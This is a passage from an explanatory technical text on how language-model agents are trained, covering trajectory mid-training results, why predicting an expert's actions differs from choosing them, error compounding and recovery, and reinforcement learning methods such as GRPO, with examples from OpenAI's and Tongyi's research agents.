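For AgentFounder, Su and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 200 billion tokens of agent-oriented data, then on 100 billion more with sequences up to four times as long. They fine-tuned this model and the original on three different mixtures of conversations and search trajectories, and tested every version on four benchmarks. The model with the extra training scored higher in all 12 comparisons, by 1.0 to 14.3 percentage points and by 6.1 on average. The largest gains were on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web.

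The share of questions that the model answered correctly in at least one of three attempts rose from 54.2 to 62.2 percent during mid-training on 315 billion tokens. The first 15 billion tokens, about 5 percent of the data, produced 3.8 of those 8 points. The comparison model had no extra training in place of mid-training, so some of the gain could have come from additional facts and reasoning practice rather than anything to do with actions.

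Lu and colleagues made a similar comparison with Youtu-LLM. Both versions had the same general training and the same final tuning, and one also had the mid-training stage, in which about 60 percent of the data was trajectories:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Questions that require research | 31.1 | 33.9 |
| xbench | Questions that require deep search | 18.0 | 19.5 |
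| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real bugs | 12.4 | 17.7 |
| EnConda-Bench | Repairing software set-ups | 19.8 | 21.5 |
| BFCL V3 | Calling functions correctly | 59.3 | 58.0 |
| τ²-Bench | Using tools while talking to a user | 12.5 | 15.0 |

The average relative improvement is 14.4 percent, but the plain average of the six scores rises by only about two points, from 25.5 to 27.6. The bug-fixing result is the most convincing. When each version had eight tries at every bug, the gap widened, with scores of 33.4 and 26.2 percent, and the margins of error hardly overlapped. The slight fall on BFCL suggests that the extra data did little for simple function calls, which the final tuning also covers.

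Here too, gains slowed as training went on, but the published figures for this are inconsistent. Lu and colleagues report a large improvement within the first 34 billion tokens, which they describe as "approximately 20% of the total". But they give the total as 340 billion, of which 34 billion is 10 percent. The total looks right, since 60 percent of it is 204 billion, close to the stated 200 billion trajectory tokens. The 20 percent may refer to those trajectory tokens alone, of which 34 billion would be 17 percent, but the text is unclear.

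A third comparison found larger effects. In *TRAJLONG*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mid-trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 30 billion tokens of general material and 10 billion tokens of raw trajectories. After fine-tuning, it scored 53.6 on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 42.1 for a model that was only fine-tuned. On SWE-bench Pro, which has longer programming tasks, it scored 35.9, compared with 24.2 for the other model.

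The improvement can't all be attributed to the trajectories, because the comparison model also wasn't trained on the general material, which included code. A version whose trajectories came only from search tasks still scored 50.3 on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while one whose trajectories came only from coding scored 52.4. Recordings of programming therefore raised the score only about two points more than recordings of searching did. The rest of the improvement came from something the two versions shared, such as the general material or practice with long sequences.

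### Learning from what happened next

Developers disagree about whether the model should also learn to predict the recorded results of actions. Peng and colleagues trained one version to predict complete trajectories and another to predict only the agent's own output. The first version scored higher on six of seven benchmarks, by 0.1 to 2.8 points, including 0.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.1 on SWE-bench Pro. The second scored 1.3 points higher on a test of financial search.

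Lu and colleagues found a clearer advantage for masking in web research. In their tests of research skills, the starting model averaged 26.2. Training on unmasked trajectories raised this to 27.5, while masking the instructions, questions and search results raised it to 29.6. Training without the mask made the model worse at planning. For coding and general tool use, masking made almost no difference.

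One explanation for both sets of results is that predicting a command's output can teach a model how programs behave, because the output often follows from code earlier in the sequence, while predicting the contents of a search page teaches it little, because they depend mostly on things outside the sequence. The differences in the results are small, so this explanation is still a guess.

Peng and colleagues got their best results by turning trajectories into questions about what had happened. Some questions asked the model to find a particular passage among similar search results, and others asked what a file contained after a series of edits. With the same amount of data, training on these questions gave scores of 54.4 on SWE-bench Verified and 36.4 on SWE-bench Pro, slightly higher than training on raw trajectories. On financial search, the questions gave 43.5 and raw trajectories 40.9.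 Trajectories are evidently useful partly because of the information in their observations, which a model can learn from without imitating anyone.

### What text and code had already taught

None of these comparisons sets a model trained on actions against one without any such training. Even the versions that skipped mid-training were fine-tuned on recorded trajectories. The nearest thing to an untrained baseline is a general-purpose Qwen model of the same size that has tools but no special preparation for these tasks. In the table below, the first two rows come from Su and colleagues, with the last two columns averaged over their three fine-tuning mixtures, and the others from Peng and colleagues:

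| Benchmark | General model with tools | Fine-tuned on trajectories | Mid-trained, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (English) | 0.5 | 26.7 | 36.7 |
| GAIA | 35.9 | 69.2 | 72.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 18.1 | 42.1 | 53.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 4.3 | 24.2 | 35.9 |

In every row, fine-tuning on trajectories accounts for a larger gain than mid-training. The general model could already answer over a third of the GAIA questions, but it found almost none of the well-hidden answers in BrowseComp, which can take dozens of searches. The comparison is rough because the general models had different final training and already supported tool calls, so they had probably seen some actions. Even so, differences of 20 to 33 points are hard to explain without the trajectories.

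The model may have learned most of what it needed from data other than the trajectories, which made up less than 2 percent of Youtu-LLM's 10.8 trillion training tokens. AgentFounder and Youtu-LLM both improved fastest at the start of mid-training, and GPT-3 learned to use a browser from 6,000 demonstrations. Such quick learning makes sense if the model already knows what a search engine is for, how to read an error message and what working code looks like, and mainly has to learn when to use that knowledge.

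Comparisons between models of different sizes also suggest that much of an agent's ability comes from its underlying model. With AgentFounder's training, models of 1 billion, 4 billion and 30 billion parameters averaged 20.4, 32.7 and 48.9 percent on web research tasks. The 28-point difference between the smallest and largest is several times the gain from mid-training. Larger models may learn more from trajectories, which could explain some of the difference, but they also bring more knowledge and better reasoning from their earlier training. The history of computer-use agents is weaker evidence. Sager and colleagues date the rapid progress of these agents to 2023, when researchers turned from agents trained mainly by reinforcement learning to ones that relied on large pre-trained models.

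The Youtu-LLM results also suggest that trajectories help more with using tools than with understanding bugs. Lu and colleagues tested separate parts of bug fixing before the final tuning. With trajectory training, their model scored 58.1 percent on using tools, compared with 47.7 percent for a Qwen model twice its size. On finding the faulty code and recognising the right fix, all the models scored between 24 and 29 percent, with or without trajectory training. These two tasks may be too hard for models this small.

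This evidence suggests that text and code supply most of the knowledge an agent uses, while recorded actions teach it to apply that knowledge over many steps. Training on text and code alone can be enough for short tasks, but a model trained that way may fail almost completely at long ones. To measure properly how much each kind of data contributes, researchers would need to start with a model that had never seen recorded actions, then train one copy on them and another on the same number of tokens of ordinary text and code.

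## Whether predicting an action is the same as choosing one

If an agent is a sequence model trained on actions, then a network that can predict what a skilled person would do next must also be able to do it. The argument for this has four steps:

1. Skilled work leaves behind sequences of observations and actions.
2. A good enough model, trained on enough of these sequences, gives the right probability to each possible next action.
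3. Drawing actions from those probabilities produces sequences like the recorded ones.
4. The recorded sequences got the work done, so the model's sequences will too.

A program that predicts a grandmaster's chess moves can play chess by making the moves it predicts. But *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) argues that predicting an expert's actions usually doesn't produce an agent as capable as the expert, even when the predictions are as good as they can be.

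The weak point is the move from predicting to producing. The probability of a whole trajectory is a product of two kinds of factor:

P(trajectory) = q(o₀) · p(a₀ | h₀) · q(o₁ | h₀, a₀) · p(a₁ | h₁) · …

Here p is the policy and q gives the environment's probability of each observation. If the model has the same p as the person who made the recordings, and the environment responds to both in the same way, all the factors match, so the model's trajectories succeed at the same rate as the recorded ones. The rates can differ if the person knew something that the recordings leave out, because the same action then has different results when the model takes it. They can also differ if small errors in the model's p add up over a long task.

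### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem of missing knowledge with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert has been told where the prize is and always opens the right box. Recordings of the expert show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. Half of the recordings read "box 1, prize" and the other half "box 2, prize".

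A model trained on these recordings predicts the expert perfectly. It assigns each box a probability of 1/2 and, after the expert's choice, assigns the prize a probability of 1.

Now suppose a program draws the action from the model instead, and the draw comes out as box 1. Let Θ be the box that holds the prize and A the box opened. The model treats its own action like one of the expert's, which by Bayes' rule gives

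P(Θ = 1 | A = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The model now predicts the prize with certainty, and would have done the same for box 2. But the draw was no better than a coin toss, so it carries no information about the boxes and the right probability is 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion, in which a model treats its own action as evidence about the world.

Their remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. In the theory of causation, do(A = 1) means that something outside the usual chain of causes set A to 1. The expert opened box 1 because the prize was there, but the model had no such reason, so the factor for the expert's choice drops out of Bayes' rule:

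P(Θ = 1 | do(A = 1)) = P(Θ = 1) = ½

P(prize | do(A = 1)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

Observations still count as evidence in the ordinary way. If the open box contains a frog, the prize must be in the other one.

A false expectation does little harm when there is only one choice to make, but it can spoil a series of choices. Ortega and colleagues also considered a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60 percent of the time, and each of the others 10 percent. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The probability that arm 3 is the best should fall from 20 percent to about 8. If the model counts its own pull as the expert's, the probability rises to 33 percent:

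(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.15 / 0.45 = 0.33

A losing pull therefore makes the model more likely to pull the same arm again. The model that made this mistake settled on a wrong arm in two of three simulated runs of 20 rounds. In one of those runs, it pulled a bad arm 19 times and won only 5 times. A model that treated its pulls as interventions settled on the best arm in all three runs.

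Language models can make the same kind of mistake. In an example from Douglas and colleagues, a model doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In its training text, people who named an author usually knew the name, so the model continues as if Maxwell were the author.

More recordings of the same kind don't help, because all of them leave out what the expert knew. Ortega and colleagues propose training the model while it takes its own actions. At each step, an expert who knows the hidden facts shows what the right action would have been. The model learns from the expert's answer, but the sequence continues from the model's own action, so the model learns not to treat its past actions as evidence about the hidden facts.

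Douglas and colleagues found that feedback from the environment can also correct the false predictions. They trained a small network on recordings of experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten of the settings were always the same, but the other five changed from game to game and only the experts knew them. The network learned to predict that the lock would open once it had set the last switches. Further training on the network's own attempts, including the failures, cut a measure of the gap between its predictions and the true chances from 1.39 to 0.18. The network's accuracy at finding the code hardly changed, going from 16.3 to 17.1 percent.

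### Asking for success

Ortega and colleagues point out that the same flaw remains when one tries to avoid bad actions by asking the model for actions that go with a good result, as Decision Transformer does with its desired score. Choosing a goal is itself an action and gives no evidence about the hidden facts, but the model processes the goal as if it were an observation.

Suppose it rains on half of all days. A person who has seen the forecast takes an umbrella only when it will rain. Dry days always go well, and rainy days with an umbrella go well half the time, so two thirds of the good days in this person's diary are dry days without an umbrella. If a model trained on the diary is asked for a good day but has not seen the forecast, it will leave the umbrella at home two thirds of the time.

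If rainy days without an umbrella always go badly, and carrying one on a dry day does no harm, the results are as follows:

| Policy without the forecast | Umbrella taken | Good days |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 50% | 62.5% |
| Imitation, asking for a good day | 33% | 58.3% |
| Always take it | 100% | 75% |

Asking for success makes the model do worse than plain imitation. A model trained only on the good days would also leave the umbrella at home two thirds of the time. Developers who keep only successful trajectories run this risk whenever success depended partly on something that wasn't recorded.

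Douglas and colleagues describe a related flaw that can occur even when no facts about the world are hidden. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and anything else loses. If the recorded players choose at random, two thirds of the winners started with a heart, because few of those who started with a diamond chose two more. A model asked for a win therefore starts with a heart two thirds of the time. It would have won by starting with a diamond, because it would then have chosen two more, but its first choice reflects how the recorded players would have continued.

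Retraining the model on its own wins gradually fixes this. In the card game, the chance of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that in finite games like this one, the process approaches the best possible policy, as long as the original players sometimes tried every action. They also tested it on noughts and crosses against a random opponent. When it went first, a model asked to win scored 0.71 before retraining and 0.83 after two rounds of retraining on its own games, with a draw counted as half a point.

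### When the observations contain enough

Ortega and colleagues concede that self-delusion often matters little in practice. If the observations reveal what the expert knew, the model's own action adds no evidence about it. For example, simple imitation would work perfectly if the box holding the prize were labeled.

In much computer work, the agent sees the same information as the person whose actions it learned from. The person who repaired the discount function, for example, saw the same code and error message. But if a colleague had told the programmer which file to look in, and the recording left that out, a model trained on many such recordings might open a file at random and treat it as the likely source of the bug. Reading the file would usually correct the mistake, because the contents are an observation that the model can check its guess against. The risk is greater when the model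 is asked who wrote a paper and has no way to look up the answer.

Trajectories written by other models should be safer in this respect than recordings of people. The model that wrote them had only its instructions and the growing sequence to work from, so the recording can include everything that influenced its actions. This no longer holds if developers remove the model's reasoning from the recording or build trajectories already knowing the answer. The searches that Youtu-LLM's developers built backwards from finished papers may have this problem, because whoever built them knew which sources the search had to find.

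### One mistake in a hundred steps

Even when nothing is hidden, a model's predictions are never quite perfect. If an agent takes the right action 99 percent of the time and a task needs 100 right actions in a row, its chance of success is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find how long a task can be before the chance of success drops to one half:

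number of steps = ln 0.5 / ln p

The answer is 69 steps when p is 0.99 and 693 when p is 0.999, so a small gain in accuracy per step allows much longer tasks. The formula assumes that p stays constant and that the agent never corrects a mistake.

After a mistake, an imitator may face observations unlike any in the expert's recordings, where it is more likely to make another, as *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) explains. In 2010, Ross and Bagnell derived the classic bound on how much this can lower the imitator's score. Suppose an expert always takes the same action in the same situation, a task has T steps worth up to one point each, and the imitator errs with probability ε in the situations the expert visits. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives their bound on the lost points as roughly the smaller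 of T and εT².

The squared term comes from adding up the worst-case loss at each step. The chance of first going wrong at any given step is at most ε, and a mistake at step t can lose all T − t + 1 remaining points, so the expected loss over the whole task is at most εT(T + 1)/2. With an error rate of 0.1 percent, this limit is about 5 points in a task of 100 steps and 20 points in a task of 200, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the worst-case loss.

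If the agent can get back on track, the loss grows much more slowly. Suppose the agent loses three points for each mistake and then carries on as before. The expected loss is 3εT, or 0.3 points over 100 steps and 0.6 over 200. The expected loss therefore depends heavily on whether the agent can undo its mistakes. It can reverse a bad edit to `discount.py`, but it can't take back an email it has sent.

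Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that squared growth isn't inevitable even without this kind of recovery. They studied imitators that minimise −ln p, the same loss that language models use. The imitator's shortfall against the expert grows only in proportion to T if the expert is deterministic, the network can represent the expert's policy, and the same network makes the decision at every step. If the whole task is worth a fixed amount regardless of its length, the bound on the shortfall doesn't depend on length. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* had earlier proved that no method can avoid squared growth, but its proof allows a separate policy for every step, so what the learner finds out at one step needn't help at the next.

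Language models use the same network at every step, but the people and other models they imitate don't always take the same action in the same situation. Foster and colleagues found that when experts vary in this way, the imitator's error can again grow with the square of the task's length, unless mistakes are recoverable in roughly the sense above. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make imitation worse.

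### How errors build up in practice

Language-model agents drift away from their training data. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared a trained model's bug-fixing runs with those of the stronger model it had learned from, and found that the runs grew further apart as they went on.

A model's mistakes can also make later mistakes more likely simply by being in the sequence. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, and had them keep a running total as new words came in, which required no planning or outside knowledge. They then replaced some of the models' earlier answers with wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and this happened in larger models too. A likely explanation is that a next-token predictor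 continues a sequence in the style of what came before, and the most probable continuation of a series of errors includes more errors. This resembles self-delusion, because the model's own mistakes serve as evidence that answers in this sequence tend to be wrong.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer didn't show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have shifted these models from continuing the text towards answering correctly, or that the models may have worked out each turn afresh because their earlier reasoning was no longer in the sequence. The difficulty of each step matters too. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models from the same family kept an accurate count when they only had to add 1 to a number they had written down.

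Results on realistic tasks are also better than the 0.99¹⁰⁰ calculation suggests. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents fail at a constant rate for every minute a human would need for the task. He withdrew the idea in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton showed the failure rate falling with time for every model. Hamilton's curve can be written as

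P(success) = 0.5^((t/m)^k)

where t is the length of the task, m is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and k is 1 if the failure rate is constant. For AI agents k is about 0.6, and for humans about 0.37. On a task four times as long as m, a constant rate would give a 6 percent chance of success, while k = 0.6 gives 20 percent and k = 0.37 gives 31 percent. On short tasks the agents do worse than a constant rate implies.

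This doesn't prove that agents correct their mistakes. The curve compares tasks of different lengths, and the rate could also fall if some tasks are much harder for agents than others and produce most of the early failures.

### Training on the way back

An imitator can learn what to do after its own mistakes if the training data includes them. In DAgger, the method from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning*, the learner acts, an expert says what it would have done in each situation that came up, and these answers are added to the data. If the mistakes are recoverable, the loss then grows with T instead of T². Ortega and colleagues propose a similar procedure against self-delusion, but they use the expert to supply answers that depend on hidden facts, rather than to give the learner practice in unfamiliar situations.

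Lauffer and colleagues used a version of this for bug fixing. A weaker model starts each repair, and a stronger one takes over at a random point in the first 30 turns. The weaker model then trains on the stronger model's turns only. In one case, the weaker model spent 29 turns failing to find the bug before the stronger one found it, wrote a fix and tested it. Models trained on successful repairs of this kind solved 13 to 14 percent more SWE-bench Verified problems (in relative terms) than models trained on complete runs by the stronger model.

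In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) had a student model and a stronger teacher model alternate at random within a run. The teacher acted less often as training went on, but it supplied the right action at every turn, whichever model was acting. A student with 8 billion parameters reached 29.8 percent on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6 points above the best of three other training methods, one of which was plain imitation.

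### Whether agents recover from mistakes

Bang, Park and colleagues tested whether computer-use agents go back after a mistake in *Lost in Recovery* (October 2026). They took tasks that an agent had completed, replayed each run up to some point, had the same model deliberately take the agent off course, and then let the agent continue. They counted a recovery only if the screen returned to its earlier state and replaying the rest of the original actions from there completed the task.

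The agents rarely went back unless told to. The table also shows what happened on ordinary OSWorld tasks when a separate model watched for errors and triggered an explicit instruction to restore an earlier state:

| Agent | Went back unprompted, within 2 steps | Within 10 steps | Tasks completed | With triggered recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 6.4% | 70.3% | 71.8% |
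| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 5.2% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 5.3% | 38.8% | 41.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 7.8% | 17.3% | 15.7% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 1.4% | 54.9% | 51.6% |

Going back is only one way to recover. An agent that has opened the wrong menu can often reach the right one from there, and this test would count that as a failure. This may be why the first three agents scored lower with more steps, since the extra steps let them get further with the task. EvoCUA-32B almost never went back, yet it completed far more tasks than Qwen3.5-9B, so restoring an earlier state can't be essential for most of this work. It matters more when a mistake has side effects, such as overwriting a file the user wanted to keep.

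Explicit instructions to go back raised the recovery rate by about 18 percentage points on average, so the agents could often go back but didn't do so without being told. EvoCUA and UI-TARS, the two agents trained extensively for computer use, gained less. Bang and colleagues suspect that training on trajectories that run straight from start to success weakens the ability to go back. The experiment can't confirm this, because the agents also differ in size and in the models they started from. Triggering recovery had only small effects on whole tasks, and with only two runs per agent, some of these effects may be due to chance.

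### When a predictor can serve as a policy

Predicting an action amounts to choosing it under two conditions. The model must have access to whatever the demonstrator's choice depended on, and either its predictions must be accurate enough for the length of the task or its mistakes must be visible and easy to fix. Fixing the discount function meets both conditions because the code and the test result are in the sequence, the repair takes only a few steps, and a failed test reveals a bad edit, which the agent can then replace. A model can't copy a stock trader who relies on private information, however many trades it has seen, because it can learn how often the trader buys but not when.

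The proposed definition of an agent doesn't specify whose actions the model learns from. Recordings of an expert can be enough for short tasks if they show everything the expert knew. For longer tasks, or when the expert knew more than the recordings show, the model also needs to learn from the results of its own actions, as in reinforcement learning.

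## Learning to act by trial and reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, something scores the result, and training makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. In the umbrella example, a model that copied a person's good days left the umbrella at home too often, because the person had seen a forecast that the model lacked. The model would do better to learn from its own days. Without a forecast, its choice has no connection with the weather, so its days would go well 75 percent of the time with the umbrella and 50 percent without it. Training that favours whatever worked would therefore lead it to take the umbrella every day, which is the best it can do without a forecast.

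### One round of training

Suppose developers want to train a model to repair code. They prepare a task, "Fix the failing discount test", and an environment they can reset, such as an isolated computer holding the online shop's files. The harness runs the model on this task several times, starting from the same files each time, and records every rollout. A verifier, which is a program that checks the result, runs the discount test and gives each rollout a reward of 1 if the test passes and 0 if it fails. A training program then uses the rollouts and rewards to update the model's parameters, and the next round starts with the updated model.

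Some tasks have no test that can check the result. Hugging Face also lists rewards based on human preferences or on another language model's judgment, and notes that a reward can come after every step instead of once at the end.

Learning by trial and reward differs from filtering a set of recordings because the process is repeated. In the earlier example, 30 percent of repairs began with running the test and succeeded 90 percent of the time, while the other 70 percent began with reading the code and succeeded 60 percent of the time. Imitating only the successes raised the share that ran the test first to 39 percent. If the resulting model makes its own attempts and developers train it on the successes, the share rises to 49 percent. A second such round raises it to 59 percent, and after ten it reaches 97 percent. Each round multiplies the odds of running the test first by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5.

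### The policy gradient

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses a more direct method, the policy gradient. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, R for the reward of an attempt and J(θ) for the average reward over many attempts. The gradient ∇J(θ) is the direction in which to change the parameters so that J rises fastest:

∇J(θ) = E[ R · Σₜ ∇ ln p(aₜ | hₜ) ]

E is the average over the model's own attempts, and p(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability the model gave to the action it took at step t. Training raises the probability of every action in an attempt in proportion to the attempt's reward.

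The environment's factors in the probability of a trajectory don't depend on θ, so they drop out of the gradient and don't appear in this formula. Developers can therefore train the model by letting it click on a website and observing the result, without knowing in advance how the website will respond.

The oldest algorithm of this kind, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. *SFR-DeepResearch* (2025) used a modified version to train its research agent. When that agent's memory grows too long, the harness prompts it to use a clean-up tool and choose which information to keep, so its actions include editing its own history.

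With rewards of only 0 and 1, failed attempts add nothing to the formula's update. Developers therefore subtract a baseline, usually the average reward, and call the difference the advantage. In the repair example the average success rate is 69 percent, so running the test first has an expected advantage of 0.9 − 0.69 = 0.21, and reading first has one of 0.6 − 0.69 = −0.09. Training now makes running the test first more likely and reading first less likely. Probabilities must add up to 1, so an equal push on every possible action has no effect. Subtracting the baseline therefore leaves the average direction of training unchanged, but it makes the direction vary less between batches of attempts.

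### Comparing attempts at the same task

The average reward depends on the task. A success on an easy task says little, while a success on a hard one is worth learning from. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematical problems, handles this by having the model attempt each task several times and comparing the attempts with each other. The advantage of attempt i is

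Âᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where rᵢ is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Four attempts at the discount repair might go like this:

| Attempt | What the agent does | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the code, runs the test, opens an unrelated file, corrects the line | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Runs the test, corrects the line in an old copy of the file | 0 | −1 |
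| 3 | Reads the code, runs the test, writes `price * percent / 100` | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Runs the test, reads the code, corrects the line | 1 | +1 |

The mean is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, which gives advantages of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. Each advantage then applies to all the tokens that the model wrote in that attempt. Leaving out some refinements, the loss is the one used for imitation with the advantage added as a weight:

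Loss = −[Σᵢ Σₜ Âᵢ mᵢₜ ln p(sᵢₜ | sᵢ₁, …, sᵢₜ₋₁)] / Σᵢ Σₜ mᵢₜ

Here sᵢₜ is token t of attempt i, and the loss mask mᵢₜ again leaves out everything the model didn't write. In attempt 1, the tokens of `pytest test_discount.py` have weight +1, so training raises their probabilities exactly as it would if the model were imitating a recording. In attempt 3, the same tokens have weight −1, so training lowers their probabilities.

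One refinement limits how much a single batch of attempts can change the model. After an update, the training program compares each token's new probability with its probability under the version that made the attempts. If the limit is 20 percent and a token's old probability was 0.5, the token stops influencing further updates once its probability rises above 0.6 if its advantage is positive, or falls below 0.4 if its advantage is negative.

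A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same reward, because none of them is better than the average. If the model solves a task half the time, this happens in 12.5 percent of groups of four. If it solves the task 5 percent of the time, it happens in 81 percent. A model that always fails can't improve this way, so developers usually start with imitation.

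### One reward for a hundred actions

The four attempts also show that the method is crude. Training makes the agent more likely to open the unrelated file, as it did in attempt 1, even though that wasted time. It also makes the agent less likely to run the test in the situations it faced in attempts 2 and 3, where running it was sensible.

Across many attempts, these errors tend to cancel. All four attempts ran the test, so that action received +1, −1, −1 and +1, which add up to 0. Sooner or later the model will also open unrelated files in attempts that fail. But cancelling takes a lot of attempts. Suppose one choice in a long task raises the chance of success from 50 to 60 percent. It takes about 200 attempts with each option before the difference is twice as large as its standard error. If the choice raises the chance only from 50 to 51 percent, it takes about 20,000. The more steps a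 task has, the less any one of them usually matters to the result, and the harder it is to find out which ones helped. (A network doesn't have to learn each choice separately, because what it learns on one task can carry over to others.)

In imitation learning, a recording gives the model the correct token at every position, whereas a reward of 0 or 1 only scores the attempt as a whole. Rewarding individual steps would give more detailed feedback, but someone has to decide in advance what a good step looks like.

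### Tasks that a program can check

Mathematics problems come with answers and code comes with tests, but ordinary computer work rarely comes with either. To train a model to colour the spreadsheet cells that fall below their column's average, developers need a spreadsheet, an instruction and a program that checks whether the model coloured the right cells. An expert can take hours to write one such task by hand.

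*CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses coding agents to do this work. For each task, one agent writes a program that sets up the starting state and another that produces the finished state. A separate agent writes the check without seeing those programs. When one agent did both jobs, the check tended to test how the finished state had been built rather than whether the task was done. The check must give 0 for the starting state and 1 for the finished one, and a scan rejects checks with flaws such as awarding points merely because a file exists. The agents get up to five rounds to agree.

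Other models then vote on whether the remaining tasks are clear and sound, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempts them to see whether they are possible. The vote removed roughly 3,100 tasks and the attempts removed 1,278, which left 32,112.

The tasks run in 16 desktop programs and 94 imitation web applications. Real websites make poor training environments because they require logins, limit the number of requests and can't be reset. An imitation mail program can start with an empty inbox for one task and a large backlog for the next, and thousands of attempts can run at once without affecting each other. The imitations are less realistic, however, because they leave out logins, network delays and most server failures.

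### OpenAI's agents

OpenAI credited reinforcement learning with much of the ability of its first two agent products. The Computer-Using Agent, released in January 2025, viewed a browser through screenshots and controlled it with a mouse and keyboard. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), supervised learning taught the model to read screens and click accurately, partly from demonstrations by human trainers. Reinforcement learning then taught it to reason, correct errors and adapt to unexpected events.

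OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) reports that the model completed 38.1 percent of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work. The best earlier system completed 22.0 percent, and people complete 72.4 percent. The model was weakest on interfaces it had seldom used in training. In one unfamiliar web editor, it formatted a short text correctly in 4 of 10 attempts.

Deep Research, released the following month, searches the web for several minutes and writes a report. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the model learned even the basic skills of searching, clicking, scrolling and using Python through reinforcement learning on browsing tasks. Another reasoning model graded its responses against known answers for some tasks and rubrics for others. OpenAI reused its methods from o1, its first reasoning model. The team had seen skills learned on mathematics, science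 and code carry over to other areas, and wondered what would happen if it trained directly on everyday tasks, according to Inference by Sequoia's *How OpenAI Built its Groundbreaking Deep Research Product ft. Isa Fulford*.

One product's model therefore learned to click from examples, and the other's learned from reward. But Deep Research began as an early version of the o3 model, which could already reason at length. OpenAI gives no score for either model before reinforcement learning, so readers have no numbers for checking its account of what each stage contributed.

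OpenAI later merged the two products into one agent, and by 2026 its general models had the same abilities. *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, credits advances in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, along with "targeted training for professional environments". Astra scores 91.5 percent on BrowseComp, a set of questions with well-hidden answers, compared with 51.5 for Deep Research. On an offline version of OSWorld 2.0 that gives partial credit, it scores 72.6 percent, up from 65.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

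OpenAI now discloses less about how its models learned to act. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written to follow European Union rules, lists synthetic data from earlier GPT models and knowledge-work examples made with experienced professionals. It mentions neither trajectories nor reinforcement learning.

### An open research agent

The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, describes a similar system in much more detail. The model has 30.5 billion parameters and uses 3.3 billion of them for each token. It first trained on trajectories during mid-training, then learned to imitate successful runs by other open models. After that, it learned by attempting research questions with five tools: web search, a page reader, Google Scholar, a file reader and Python.

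The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Tongyi's developers used a version of GRPO that compares each attempt with the average of the others in its group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1 then give advantages of about +0.67 for the successes and −0.67 for the failures, instead of +1 and −1 under GRPO's original formula. The original formula puts more weight on rare successes. If only one attempt in eight succeeds, it gives that attempt an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1.0 under Tongyi's method.

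The developers concluded that good data and a stable environment mattered more than the choice of algorithm. If a search engine fails during an attempt, the model can lose the reward for a sensible plan, so they added software that retried failed tool requests and switched to backup services. For cheap experiments, they built an offline copy of Wikipedia with its own search tools, and rewards there rose much as they did on the live web.

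They also kept changing the questions. Before training, they removed questions that the model always or never answered correctly. As the model improved, they replaced questions that had become too easy with harder ones that it had begun to solve. They also had to remove some failed attempts, such as those that ran out of space before giving an answer, because training on all the failures eventually made the model collapse.

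In one experiment, the limit on an attempt's length affected what the model learned. The developers trained three versions with limits of 32,000, 48,000 and 64,000 tokens, all on questions chosen to suit the largest limit. The version with the largest limit wrote increasingly long attempts and earned the highest rewards. The one with the smallest limit learned to write shorter attempts without being told to, because attempts that hit the limit earned nothing.

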